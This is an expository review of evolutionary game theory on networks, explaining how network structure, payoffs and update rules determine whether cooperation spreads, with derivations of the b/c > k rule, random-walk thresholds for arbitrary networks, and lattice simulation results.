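# How network structure affects whether cooperative and responsible behaviour emerges among interacting agents

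## What it means for a network to help or hinder cooperation

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. The agents may be people, firms, animals or computer programs. For example, when fishing fleets share one stock of fish, every captain profits from a bigger catch, but the stock collapses if every captain takes one. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a central planner could easily improve on the selfish outcome, but that without a planner each agent's own incentives undo the improvement. Since the early 1990s, biologists, physicists and economists have studied whether the network of interactions among agents might take the planner's place. Each point in the network is an agent, and a link between two agents means that they interact.

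### The donation game in a well-mixed population

The simplest dilemma in this literature is the donation game. Each of two players chooses either to cooperate, by paying a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, or to defect, by paying nothing. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. A player therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

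In a well-mixed population, any agent may meet any other with equal chance. If 50 of 101 agents cooperate, each cooperator has 49 cooperators among its 100 possible partners, so it earns 3 × 0.49 − 1 = 0.47 per encounter on average. A defector has 50 and earns 3 × 0.50 = 1.50. The gap would be about the same with 5 cooperators or with 95. If agents copy those who earn more, cooperators become rarer at every step. Each agent that switches to defection raises its own earnings but lowers the population's average, which falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects.

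The standard mathematical form of this process is the replicator equation, in which a behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For the donation game in a very large population it reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -c\,x(1-x),$$

where x is the share of cooperators. The benefit b has dropped out. Raising it from 3 to 300 would not slow the decline, because the extra benefit reaches defectors as often as it reaches cooperators. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, draw the general conclusion for dilemmas of this type: from any starting point that includes some defectors, the replicator equation leads to a population made up entirely of them.

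A network can change this result if it gives cooperators more of the benefit than defectors. Suppose that 70% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 30% of a defector's. The cooperator then earns 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1 and the defector earns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so copying the higher earner spreads cooperation. For this to happen, the gap between the two shares must exceed c/b, which is one third with these payoffs. Network reciprocity is the survival of cooperation because cooperators mostly meet other cooperators nearby. It does not require agents to be kind, remember anything or recognise anyone.

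### Other dilemmas, other baselines

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Taylor and Nowak define the general game by four payoffs ranked T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) gives the donation game's payoffs as T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The gain from defecting is therefore always c, whereas in the general game it can depend on what the partner does.

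Two other games also have two players with two choices each, but they pose different problems. In the snowdrift game, snow has trapped two drivers at opposite ends of a road. Each would like the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so the best move is the opposite of the partner's. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and the best move is to match the partner. Roca and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the snowdrift game to the temptation to exploit a cooperator, and that of the stag hunt to the risk of cooperating alone. The prisoner's dilemma contains both. The payoffs below are their examples, except those for the donation game.

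| Game | R | S | T | P | Outcome of imitation in a large well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | Cooperators disappear |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Cooperators disappear |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | One third of agents cooperate |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | All cooperate if more than half do so at the start; none if fewer do |

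The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In a simple version, four players have one unit each, and any contributions to a common pot are doubled and divided equally among all four. A player gets back only half of each unit contributed, so each does better by keeping their unit, but if all four contribute, each ends with two units instead of one. Contributors cannot choose who in the group benefits, which makes free riders harder to exclude.

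A network helps cooperation if it produces more of it than a well-mixed population with the same payoffs and the same way of changing behaviour, and hinders it if it produces less. Every claim that a network helps therefore depends on the baseline in the last column of the table. By this measure, a network can hinder cooperation in the snowdrift game, where the baseline share of cooperators is one third, but not in the donation game, where it is zero. Much of the literature still concentrates on the prisoner's dilemma. There is a case for this, since *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* describes it as the worst case for cooperation among the social dilemmas.

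### Describing a network

An example network has six agents, A to F, and six links. A is linked to B, C, D and E. B is also linked to C, and E to F.

An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, so A has degree 4, B, C and E have degree 2, and D and F have degree 1. The average degree is 2. A is a hub, an agent with far more neighbours than most. An agent's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are linked. A's four neighbours form six pairs, and only B and C are linked, so A's clustering coefficient is 1/6. B's is 1, because its only two neighbours, A and C, are linked. The path length between two agents is the smallest number of links that leads from one to the other. B reaches F in three steps, through A and E, and the average path length over all fifteen pairs is 1.8.

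Researchers rarely have the complete map of a real network, and when they do it is hard to vary one property of it at a time. Most studies therefore use a handful of standard types:

- **Complete network.** Every agent has a link to every other. This is the well-mixed population in network form.
- **Ring.** Agents stand in a circle and have links to their nearest neighbours, one or more on each side. Paths are long. In a ring of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each, the average path is about 50 links and the clustering coefficient is two thirds.
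- **Lattice.** Agents sit on a grid, usually with four neighbours, or with eight if diagonals count. The four-neighbour grid has no clustering at all, since no two neighbours of an agent touch.
- **Random regular network.** Every agent has the same degree, but chance decides the partners. Clustering is close to zero in a large network, so a comparison with a clustered ring of the same degree helps to separate the effect of having few neighbours from the effect of having neighbours who know each other.
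- **Small-world network.** Start from the clustered ring and redirect a small share of its links to agents picked at random. Each shortcut brings two whole neighbourhoods closer together, so paths shorten drastically, towards the three or so steps of a random network of that size, while clustering hardly changes.
- **Scale-free network.** Most agents have few links and a few have very many.

In a scale-free network, the proportion of agents with degree k falls off as a power of k. Newman, in *The structure and function of complex networks*, lists citations between papers, the World Wide Web and telephone calls among the networks where researchers have observed this pattern. As a rule of thumb, he gives the degree of the biggest hub as growing roughly as n^(1/(α−1)) in a network of n agents with exponent α. With 10,000 agents and an exponent of 3, the biggest hub would have on the order of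 100 links, while most agents may have only a handful. Scale-free networks are the extreme case of heterogeneous networks, in which degrees differ widely.

### Payoffs, update rules and links

To predict whether a network will help or hinder cooperation, a study has to specify the payoffs, the update rule (how agents change their behaviour) and whether links are fixed or chosen by the agents, as well as the network's structure.

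An agent's payoff depends on whether the results of its separate games are summed or averaged. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues sum them in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, so a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck. Summing means that a hub that plays a hundred games can earn far more than an agent that plays two, while averaging removes the advantage of playing more games.

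Changing the update rule can reverse whether a network helps or hinders cooperation, as a ring shows. Each agent on the ring has two neighbours, and a cooperator gives up c = 1 per neighbour to provide that neighbour with b = 3. When a long row of cooperators borders a long row of defectors, a cooperator well inside its row earns 6 − 2 = 4, while the last cooperator before the border earns 3 − 2 = 1. The first defector beyond the border earns 3, and the defectors behind it earn nothing.

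Under unconditional imitation, each agent copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earns more than it does. The cooperator at the border has a cooperating neighbour that earns 4 and a defecting neighbour that earns 3, so it keeps cooperating. The defector at the border already earns more than either of its neighbours, so it keeps defecting and the border doesn't move.

Under the replicator rule, an agent compares its earnings with those of one randomly chosen neighbour and, if the neighbour earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. The cooperator at the border earns 1 and the defector beside it earns 3, so the cooperator eventually switches. The defector never has a neighbour that earns more, so it never switches, and defection spreads until no cooperators remain.

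Ohtsuki and colleagues mainly study death–birth updating, in which a randomly chosen agent vacates its place and its neighbours compete to fill it, with chances proportional to their fitness (a constant plus their payoff). If the cooperator at the border vacates its place, a cooperator with a payoff of 4 competes against a defector with 3. If the defector at the border does, the payoffs are 1 and 0. The cooperator has the better odds in both cases, so the border tends to advance into the defectors' territory. This holds on the ring whenever b/c exceeds 2. That threshold is the ring's critical benefit-to-cost ratio, the value of b/c above which a network favours cooperation under a given update rule.

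Under another rule, best response, which is common in economics, an agent chooses the action with the highest payoff given what its neighbours are doing now. In any prisoner's dilemma that action is to defect, so no arrangement of fixed links can sustain cooperation under this rule. The claim that "networks promote cooperation" therefore seems incomplete. Roca and colleagues reached a similar view after simulating many combinations of game, network and rule, finding no general influence of population structure, even for one particular type of network. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) likewise describes the effect as dependent on the update rule, the type of dilemma and the spatial details.

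Ohtsuki and colleagues hold links fixed, so an agent cannot leave an exploitative neighbour. *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2010) models agents that either imitate their partners or adjust their links. Rewiring, the cutting and forming of links during play, lets agents respond to defection without defecting themselves. It also makes the network partly a result of behaviour as well as a cause of it.

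### What researchers measure

The most common measure is the share of agents that cooperate once the population has settled. Mathematical work often uses the fixation probability instead, which is the chance that a single cooperator in a population of defectors takes over. If behaviour made no difference to success, that chance would be 1/N in a population of N agents. Ohtsuki and colleagues say selection favours the emergence of cooperation when the chance exceeds 1/N. This is a modest standard, since a chance of 1.2% would meet it in a population of 100, even though the lone cooperator would still die out 988 times in 1,000.

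Another measure is how long cooperation lasts, which can lead to a different conclusion from the final outcome. Roca and colleagues describe a snowdrift game in a finite well-mixed population that almost always ends with no cooperators. When agents play many rounds between changes of behaviour, however, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, and until then cooperators and defectors coexist, with cooperators at around 19%. Cooperation would therefore persist over any realistic period of observation, even though it fails if judged only by the final outcome.

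### Cooperation and responsible behaviour

All these measures count what agents do for one another. Responsible behaviour is broader, because it means accepting a personal loss to avoid imposing harm or risk on others, including people outside the network. Agents can cooperate fully with one another and still act irresponsibly towards outsiders. In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for incriminating the other. The suspects cooperate by staying silent. If they are guilty, their cooperation harms everyone with an interest in seeing the crime solved. Firms that keep to a price-fixing agreement cooperate in the same sense, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

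Suppose that in a donation game, each act of help gives the receiver 3 units, takes 1 from the giver, and does 4 units of damage to someone outside the network. The members together gain 2 units from each act, but the world as a whole loses 2. A network that raises cooperation from 10% to 90% therefore multiplies the harm by nine, yet it would count as a success by every standard measure.

The gap between cooperation among members and responsible behaviour toward outsiders is likely to persist even when cooperation does not directly harm outsiders. Network reciprocity works because help returns to the helper through neighbours who also help, but an outsider who is spared harm has no link through which to return anything. Evidence that a network sustains cooperation among its members therefore applies to responsible behaviour only if something else connects the two, such as a neighbour who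 punishes recklessness or a risk that also falls on the members.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can prove that a condition such as a critical benefit-to-cost ratio follows from stated assumptions. These are usually that agents behave very simply and that the game only slightly affects their success. Simulations of agents that copy successful neighbours can handle networks and payoffs too irregular for proof, but each result is specific to the update rule used. Models of a technology race apply the same tools to a choice between safe and unsafe development, which is closer to responsible behaviour than the donation game is. In reinforcement-learning studies, agents learn from their own rewards instead of imitating others, so these studies can test whether a network effect persists when agents learn differently.

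None of this work can establish how people change their behaviour, which requires experiments. Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed having people play a prisoner's dilemma on different networks to see whether those with fewer connections cooperate more. Random assignment to networks lets an experimenter attribute a difference to structure, but these experiments involve small groups, short sessions and low stakes. Simulations with language-model agents allow the same control over structure at larger scale, but they are evidence about particular models under particular prompts, and showing that people or other models would act alike takes separate work. Observing AI agents outside designed experiments shows how they behave under real conditions and can reveal conduct that no experimenter thought to look for. However, it seldom offers a comparison group, so it can rarely settle whether the network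 was the cause.

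## Mathematical results on when a network favours cooperation

### The b/c > k rule

On the ring of the previous section, cooperators gain ground under death–birth updating when b/c exceeds 2, which is also the number of neighbours each agent has. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that the match is no coincidence. In a large network where every agent has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation if

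$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

The network favours cooperation when the benefit of help to the recipient is more than k times the helper's loss, where k is the number of neighbours each agent has. With four neighbours, for example, the benefit must be more than four times the loss, and with ten, more than ten times. Above this threshold, a lone cooperator among defectors has a better than 1/N chance of taking over a population of N agents, and a lone defector among cooperators has a worse than 1/N chance. The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning that the game makes only a small difference to an agent's success.

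To see where k comes from, suppose an agent vacates its place and two of its neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete to fill it. The departed agent gave both the same benefit, so any difference in the benefits they receive comes from each one's other k − 1 neighbours. The cooperator loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its payoff therefore differs from the defector's by b times how many more cooperator neighbours it has than the defector, minus ck.

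The number of extra cooperators is, on average, exactly one. Ohtsuki and colleagues derive this in their supplement by tracking the links between cooperators. Let q(C|D) be the probability that a given neighbour of a defector cooperates, and q(C|C) the probability that a given neighbour of a cooperator does.

- When a cooperator takes over a defector's place, the neighbour it descends from is certain to be a cooperator, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours is one with chance q(C|D). The network gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links between cooperators.
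- When a defector takes over a cooperator's place, the neighbour it descends from is certain to be a defector. The network loses (k − 1)q(C|C) links between cooperators.

Under weak selection these two events happen almost equally often, so the number of such links settles where gains equal losses:

$$1 + (k-1)\,q(C|D) = (k-1)\,q(C|C).$$

The cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has among its own. Its payoff advantage is b − ck, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

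For example, if k = 4 and half the population cooperates, two of the cooperator's three other neighbours cooperate, compared with one of the defector's three. If b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 10 − 4 = 6 from these dealings and the defector earns 5. If b falls to 3, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3.

The rule is a special case of the condition in the previous section, that the share of partners who cooperate must be higher for cooperators than for defectors by more than c/b. If cooperators have one extra cooperating partner out of k, the gap is 1/k, and the condition becomes b/c > k. Each extra neighbour raises the cost of cooperating, but the advantage remains one cooperating neighbour, so cooperation does better in sparse networks. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that the rule resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that evolution favours helping a relative if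 b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is the degree of relatedness.

They tested the rule by simulating rings, lattices, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks of 100 and 500 agents, with a million runs for each setting. In these runs, b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient. The ratio b/c had to exceed k by a wider margin in the smaller population, and by a wider margin still in networks with unequal degrees and an average of ten neighbours. Some discrepancy is unsurprising, because the derivation assumes the network has no closed loops, and clustered networks have many.

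### Why birth–death updating gives no help

Birth–death updating reverses the order of events. An agent first reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a randomly chosen neighbour. The number of cooperators can change only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and under this rule those two compete directly.

The cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector among its other k − 1 neighbours. But the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both have the same number of cooperating neighbours in total. In the example with k = 4, that number is two. Both receive 2b, but only the cooperator loses 4c. The gap of −ck does not depend on b, as was also true in the well-mixed population, so no value of b can close it. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* proves that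 under weak selection, birth–death updating never favours cooperation on a regular network, whatever the initial number and placement of cooperators.

Cooperation can survive under death–birth updating because the individuals competing for a vacant place are two steps apart, on either side of it. Each can therefore have neighbours who do not benefit the other.

Imitation updating favours cooperation less than death–birth updating but more than birth–death updating. A randomly chosen agent either keeps its own behaviour or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues find that the threshold rises to k + 2. It rises because an agent with a high payoff is less likely to change under this rule, and defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators they face. On the ring, the threshold becomes 4, so cooperators retreat when b = 3 and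 c = 1, although they advance with the same payoffs under death–birth updating. In a well-mixed population, all three update rules lead to nearly the same result.

### Small and dense networks

The k rule is a limit for large populations. For a regular network of N agents under death–birth updating, the exact threshold is

$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}.$$

Taylor, Day and Wild derived the condition for highly symmetric networks in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, and Chen later proved it for all regular networks. The correction is small in sparse networks but grows quickly with density.

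| Neighbours per agent (k) | Threshold, N = 100 | Threshold, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 12.25 | 10.18 |
| 40 | 196 | 43.4 |
| 50 | none | 55.4 |

When N = 100 and k = 50, each agent is linked to half the population and the denominator is zero. An agent's help then benefits its competitors as much as its own kind. With more than 50 neighbours per agent, the formula gives a negative value, and a larger benefit reduces the cooperator's chances. Selection can then favour spite, which means lowering one's own payoff to harm others.

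McAvoy and Allen (2019), in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*, give the chance of takeover itself. For a lone cooperator on a regular network, with payoffs averaged over neighbours, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\delta}{2N}\left[\,b\left(\frac{N}{k}-2\right) - c\,(N-2)\right],$$

where δ is the strength of selection. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, the chance is 1.085%, compared with 1% for a behaviour that makes no difference. Passing the threshold in this case means about eight extra takeovers in 10,000 attempts.

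The threshold is the same wherever a lone cooperator starts, and the same for any number of cooperators placed at random. Deliberate placement does change it, and *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* gives a formula for every starting arrangement. In a network of twelve agents with three neighbours each, b/c must exceed 5 for a lone cooperator, 4.67 for two adjacent cooperators that share no neighbour, and 5.4 for two cooperators at least three steps apart. Adding cooperators in the wrong places can even mean that no b/c is high enough. In one of the paper's example networks, the threshold is 28 for any lone cooperator, but a particular larger group has none.

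Richter (2018), in *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios*, examined regular networks of 8 to 14 agents, up to 10,000 for each combination of size and degree. With one cooperator, all networks of the same size and degree had the same benefit-to-cost threshold for favouring cooperation. With two or more, the threshold varied across networks, usually most when half the agents cooperated. In large networks, the threshold approaches the degree, k, however the cooperators are arranged. Choosing where to place cooperators therefore seems useful mainly in small groups.

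### Other games between two players

The donation game has one number to vary, b/c, whereas a general game has the four payoffs R, S, T and P. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, prove that for a wide range of networks and update rules, weak selection favours cooperation over defection when

$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P.$$

The network and the update rule enter only through the number σ. It measures how much more weight falls on meetings between agents of the same kind (R and P) than on mixed meetings (S and T). In a large well-mixed population σ = 1. In a large regular network under death–birth updating,

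$$\sigma = \frac{k+1}{k-1},$$

which is 3 on a ring, 1.67 with four neighbours and 1.22 with ten.

With the donation game's payoffs, the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{\sigma+1}{\sigma-1} = \frac{2k}{2} = k,$$

so it returns the earlier rule. Applied to the example payoffs of the previous section, it gives quite different answers for different dilemmas.

| Game | R, S, T, P | σ must exceed | Degrees that favour cooperation |
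|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 2, −1, 3, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 3, 1, 5, 0 | 1.33 | 2 to 6 |
| Stag hunt | 6, 1, 5, 2 | 1 | any |

Here, a network favours cooperation if a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a single defector is. In the donation game, this test always agrees with comparing the cooperator's chance with 1/N, but in other games the two can disagree. In the snowdrift game with ten neighbours, the inequalities in the supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues imply that both chances are above 1/N and that the defector's is higher. Selection helps whichever behaviour is rare, as expected in a game where the best move is the opposite of the partner's. A study that reported only the cooperator's chance would therefore count the network as favourable, although it is not by the definition used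 here.

### Random walks and the threshold for any network

Few real networks are regular, but before 2016 researchers had studied networks with unequal degrees mainly through simulations, approximations and special cases. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact threshold for any network under death–birth updating and weak selection, including networks with links of unequal strength. Their main analysis averages each agent's payoff over its neighbours.

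The method traces behaviour backwards in time. If the game has almost no influence, each agent copied its behaviour from a random neighbour, who copied it from a random neighbour, and so on, so the line of descent is a random walk through the network. The walks from two agents meet at their most recent common ancestor, and the expected time until they meet is the coalescence time. It also equals the expected time that the two agents spend with different behaviours before one behaviour takes over, so agents with short coalescence times tend to behave alike.

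Now start at one agent, take n random steps and place a second walker at the end of that path. Let tₙ be the expected time until the two walkers meet, averaged over starting points in proportion to their degree. If T is the total time until one behaviour takes over, agents n steps apart behave alike for a time T − tₙ. This is enough to compare a cooperator with its competitors, which sit two steps away:

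- The cooperator pays c for the whole time T and receives b from a neighbour for a time T − t₁.
- The competitor pays c for a time T − t₂, while it cooperates too. Its own neighbours are three steps from the original cooperator, so it receives b for a time T − t₃.

The cooperator does better if −cT + b(T − t₁) exceeds −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃). T cancels, leaving b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so the threshold is

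$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}.$$

For 100 agents with four neighbours each, t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122, which gives 98/23 = 4.26 again. For other networks, a computer finds the coalescence times by solving a set of linear equations.

Suppose that an agent picks one of its neighbours at random, with stronger links more likely to be chosen, and that the neighbour then picks in the same way. Allen and colleagues find that cooperation does best when the neighbour is likely to pick the first agent in return. This probability explains much of the variation in the threshold. If every agent has k equally strong links, the probability is 1/k, and the threshold in a large network is k.

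Strong ties can therefore make up for a large number of neighbours. In a large network where everyone has ten neighbours and all links are equally strong, the threshold is 10. If one mutual partner accounts for half of each agent's interactions, the threshold falls to 3.6 under the formula of Allen and colleagues. Even a complete network of 100 agents, where cooperation cannot otherwise be favoured, can support it if everyone has one partner whose link is more than 12 times as strong as the others. For networks in which every agent's links add up to the same total strength, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) summarises the effect of structure as an "effective degree", which is an agent's number of neighbours adjusted for the strength of its ties.

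### Stars and joined stars

A star consists of one hub and many leaves, each linked only to the hub. A random walk on a star alternates between hub and leaf, so one-step and three-step walks both connect the hub to some leaf. Hence t₃ = t₁, the denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

This result follows from how vacant places are filled. When the hub vacates its place, the leaves compete for it. All the leaves have received the same benefit from the hub, but cooperating leaves are at a disadvantage because they gave up some payoff to help the hub. When a leaf vacates its place, the hub is its only neighbour and fills the place unopposed. The benefit of cooperation therefore can never decide who fills a vacant place.

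If two stars have many leaves, linking their hubs lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2. Suppose one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and payoffs averaged over neighbours. Agents in the cooperating star earn about 2 and agents in the defecting star about 0. If the defecting hub vacates its place, the cooperating hub competes to fill it against leaves that earn nothing. If the cooperating hub vacates its place, its leaves, which earn 2 each, compete against a defecting hub that earns almost nothing. Both contests favour cooperators, and each star's leaves soon adopt their hub's strategy. The threshold stays above 1, presumably because cooperators first have to take over a star from within, where they are at a disadvantage.

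For a network of m large stars whose hubs are all linked to each other, Allen and colleagues obtain a threshold of (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). This is 2 for three stars and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as m grows. Nodes in such a network have about 2 neighbours on average, so the threshold can be lower than the average degree, contrary to what the b/c > k rule would suggest.

The choice of links matters as much as their number. Joining two stars through a pair of leaves gives a threshold of 3 instead of 5/2. Linking the leaves of a single star in pairs, in the shape of a ceiling fan, gives 8. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to dense groups and scale-free networks as well as stars, and describes a ring of stars as "a super-promoter of cooperation". A few links between groups can thus change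 the prospects of cooperation without any change inside the groups, though a planner would need to know the structure well to exploit this.

### A survey of random networks

Special shapes such as joined stars show what is possible but may not be typical. Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, generated from ten standard models. The threshold was positive in 71% of them, so a large enough benefit would favour cooperation on those networks. Most of the others had negative thresholds, which means selection can favour spite.

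Every positive threshold in the survey was higher than the network's average degree. The b/c > k rule therefore gave a lower bound for these networks, though joined stars are an exception to it. As the average degree rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible. But networks with the same average degree often had very different thresholds, and so did networks with the same average degree among neighbours, a measure that other researchers had proposed as an approximation. Even a full list of degrees doesn't determine the threshold, since some networks of six agents have the same degrees (3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1) but different thresholds.

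The 71% describes ten models at chosen settings and is not an estimate for real social networks. Allen and colleagues also checked every connected network of up to seven agents and found that a lower proportion had a positive threshold: 1 of 6 networks with four agents, 7 of 21 with five, 43 of 112 with six and 400 of 853 with seven. Many very small networks are close to complete, and complete networks never favour cooperation in the donation game.

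Whether a real network favours cooperation can depend on what counts as a link. Allen and colleagues examined records of associations among Grevy's zebras and among Asiatic wild asses. If every observed association counts equally, both networks are so dense that they act like well-mixed populations. But if preferred companions count for much more than occasional ones, the same herds can support cooperation. Researchers who map human or software networks face the same choice, and a map that records contact but not its frequency could lead them to the wrong conclusion about whether the network supports cooperation.

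### How far the results reach

The exact formulas are possible only because they assume weak selection. Without that assumption, as Allen and colleagues note, no efficient general method can predict the winner on an arbitrary network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They tested their formula in simulations where cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, a reduction that biologists have measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast, and the predicted thresholds remained highly accurate on four types of network with 100 agents. These results suggest that the formula is reliable for behaviours with small effects. They don't cover a choice that decides whether a firm survives, or a rule such as always copying the best neighbour, under which the ring's border didn't move.

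The formulas also assume that agents only copy. They don't remember past partners, reward or punish them, or work out which behaviour would give the highest payoff. Even small changes to the copying rule can change the threshold. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) lets agents give some weight to their own behaviour when they update. On two stars joined at their hubs, the threshold is more sensitive to how much weight the leaves give their own behaviour than to how much the hubs give theirs. Any test of the b/c > k rule with people therefore also tests whether they copy in the way the formulas assume.

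The benefit b in these formulas is what neighbours receive. A costly act that protects only outsiders has b = 0, so it cannot meet any positive threshold.

A lower threshold doesn't always make a network better for cooperation. McAvoy and Allen show this with two networks of 50 agents, under death–birth updating with summed payoffs. At b = 10 and c = 1, which is above both thresholds, selection raises a lone cooperator's chance of takeover more on the network with the higher threshold.

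As an invented example, suppose that selection changes the chance of takeover in proportion to 2b − 8c on one network and 5b − 30c on another. The thresholds for b/c are 4 and 6. At b = 5 and c = 1, the effects are 2 and −5, so only the network with the lower threshold favours cooperation. At b = 10 and c = 1, they are 12 and 20, so the network with the higher threshold favours it more strongly. The threshold gives the point at which selection starts to help, but not how strongly it helps beyond that point. Someone choosing between two structures for a known benefit and cost should therefore compare the chances of takeover directly.

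### Payoffs that change with behaviour

The payoffs have been fixed so far, but in many real dilemmas, such as a shared fishery, today's behaviour affects what cooperation is worth tomorrow. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* extends the random-walk method to this case for any network. In its main model, every link has its own game. If both partners cooperate, helping on that link is worth b₁ in the next round, and otherwise it is worth a smaller amount, b₂.

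In the donation game this lowers the threshold, because the higher benefit goes only to pairs of cooperators, and cooperative clusters consist of such pairs. A rough calculation for large regular networks assumes that each pair stays in the game that its own behaviour produces. Mutual cooperators then earn R = b₁ − c, while a defector exploiting a cooperator earns T = b₂. With k = 4 and b₁ − b₂ = c, the σ condition requires b₁/c above 2.5 instead of 4.

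The paper also reports such reductions on irregular networks. When b₁ − b₂ = c, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.92 for two large stars joined at their hubs, and from 8.0 to 5.6 for the ceiling fan. On one scale-free network with c = 1, cooperation needs a benefit of about 9.92 if payoffs are fixed. If payoffs can change, benefits of 7 and 6 are enough, although neither would be enough alone. Changing payoffs can also make cooperation favoured under pairwise comparison, where an agent compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. With fixed payoffs, this rule never favours cooperation in the donation game on regular networks.

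In the snowdrift game, reducing the benefit whenever only one partner cooperates instead raises the threshold, from 0.89 to 1.07 for the joined stars and from 1.13 to 1.52 for the ceiling fan. A lone shoveller also benefits from the cleared road, so the reduction hurts cooperators when they are rare and mostly meet defectors. The threshold also rises in a two-player public goods game, where each contribution benefits both players equally.

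These snowdrift results use the comparison with 1/N. If the test is instead whether cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over a random regular network, the change in payoffs makes no difference in the snowdrift game. The calculation replaces the changing game with a fixed one that has equivalent average payoffs, and the paper describes this as an approximation that captures only part of the process. Its simulations on a scale-free network closely match the predicted thresholds under weak selection, and the effect in each game has the same direction in its simulations of strong selection.

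## Simulations of agents that copy successful neighbours

The formulas in the previous section hold when the game barely affects an agent's success. Simulations can drop that assumption, because a computer tracks every agent and lets it copy a successful neighbour however large the payoff differences are. Much of this literature is a debate about which results still hold when the network, payoffs or update rule changes.

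### The border on a lattice

Nowak and May (1992) started this line of work with *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*. They placed agents on a square lattice, each with eight neighbours, including diagonals. As *Necessity and Chance* describes the model, agents had no memory and nothing was random once the game had begun. In each round, every agent played all its neighbours and added up its payoffs. All agents then simultaneously copied their best-paid neighbour, using the unconditional imitation rule from the earlier ring example.

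Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T against a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero (R = 1, S = P = 0). This game is a borderline prisoner's dilemma because cooperators and defectors earn the same against a defector. Szabó and Fáth report that giving the exploited cooperator a small loss doesn't change the results qualitatively.

In a well-mixed population, cooperators disappear whenever T exceeds 1. On the lattice, whether they survive depends on what happens at their borders with defectors. A straight border between two large blocks is the easiest case to work out.

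| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row behind the border | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | 5 | 5 |
| Defector at the border | 3 | 3T |
| Defector one row behind the border | 0 | 0 |

A defector at the border earns 3T, and its cooperating neighbours earn 5. It switches if 5 > 3T, so cooperators advance when T is below 5/3. A cooperator at the border has a cooperator behind it that earns 8 and defectors in front that earn 3T, so it switches only if T is above 8/3. The border does not move when T is between 5/3 and 8/3, and cooperators retreat when T is above 8/3.

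With donation-game payoffs, a cooperator at the border earns 5b − 8c and a defector there earns 3b, so cooperators advance when b/c exceeds 4. This threshold is half the one given by the b/c > k rule for eight neighbours. On the ring, the border did not move under the same copying rule because a cooperator there had no more cooperating neighbours than the defector it faced.

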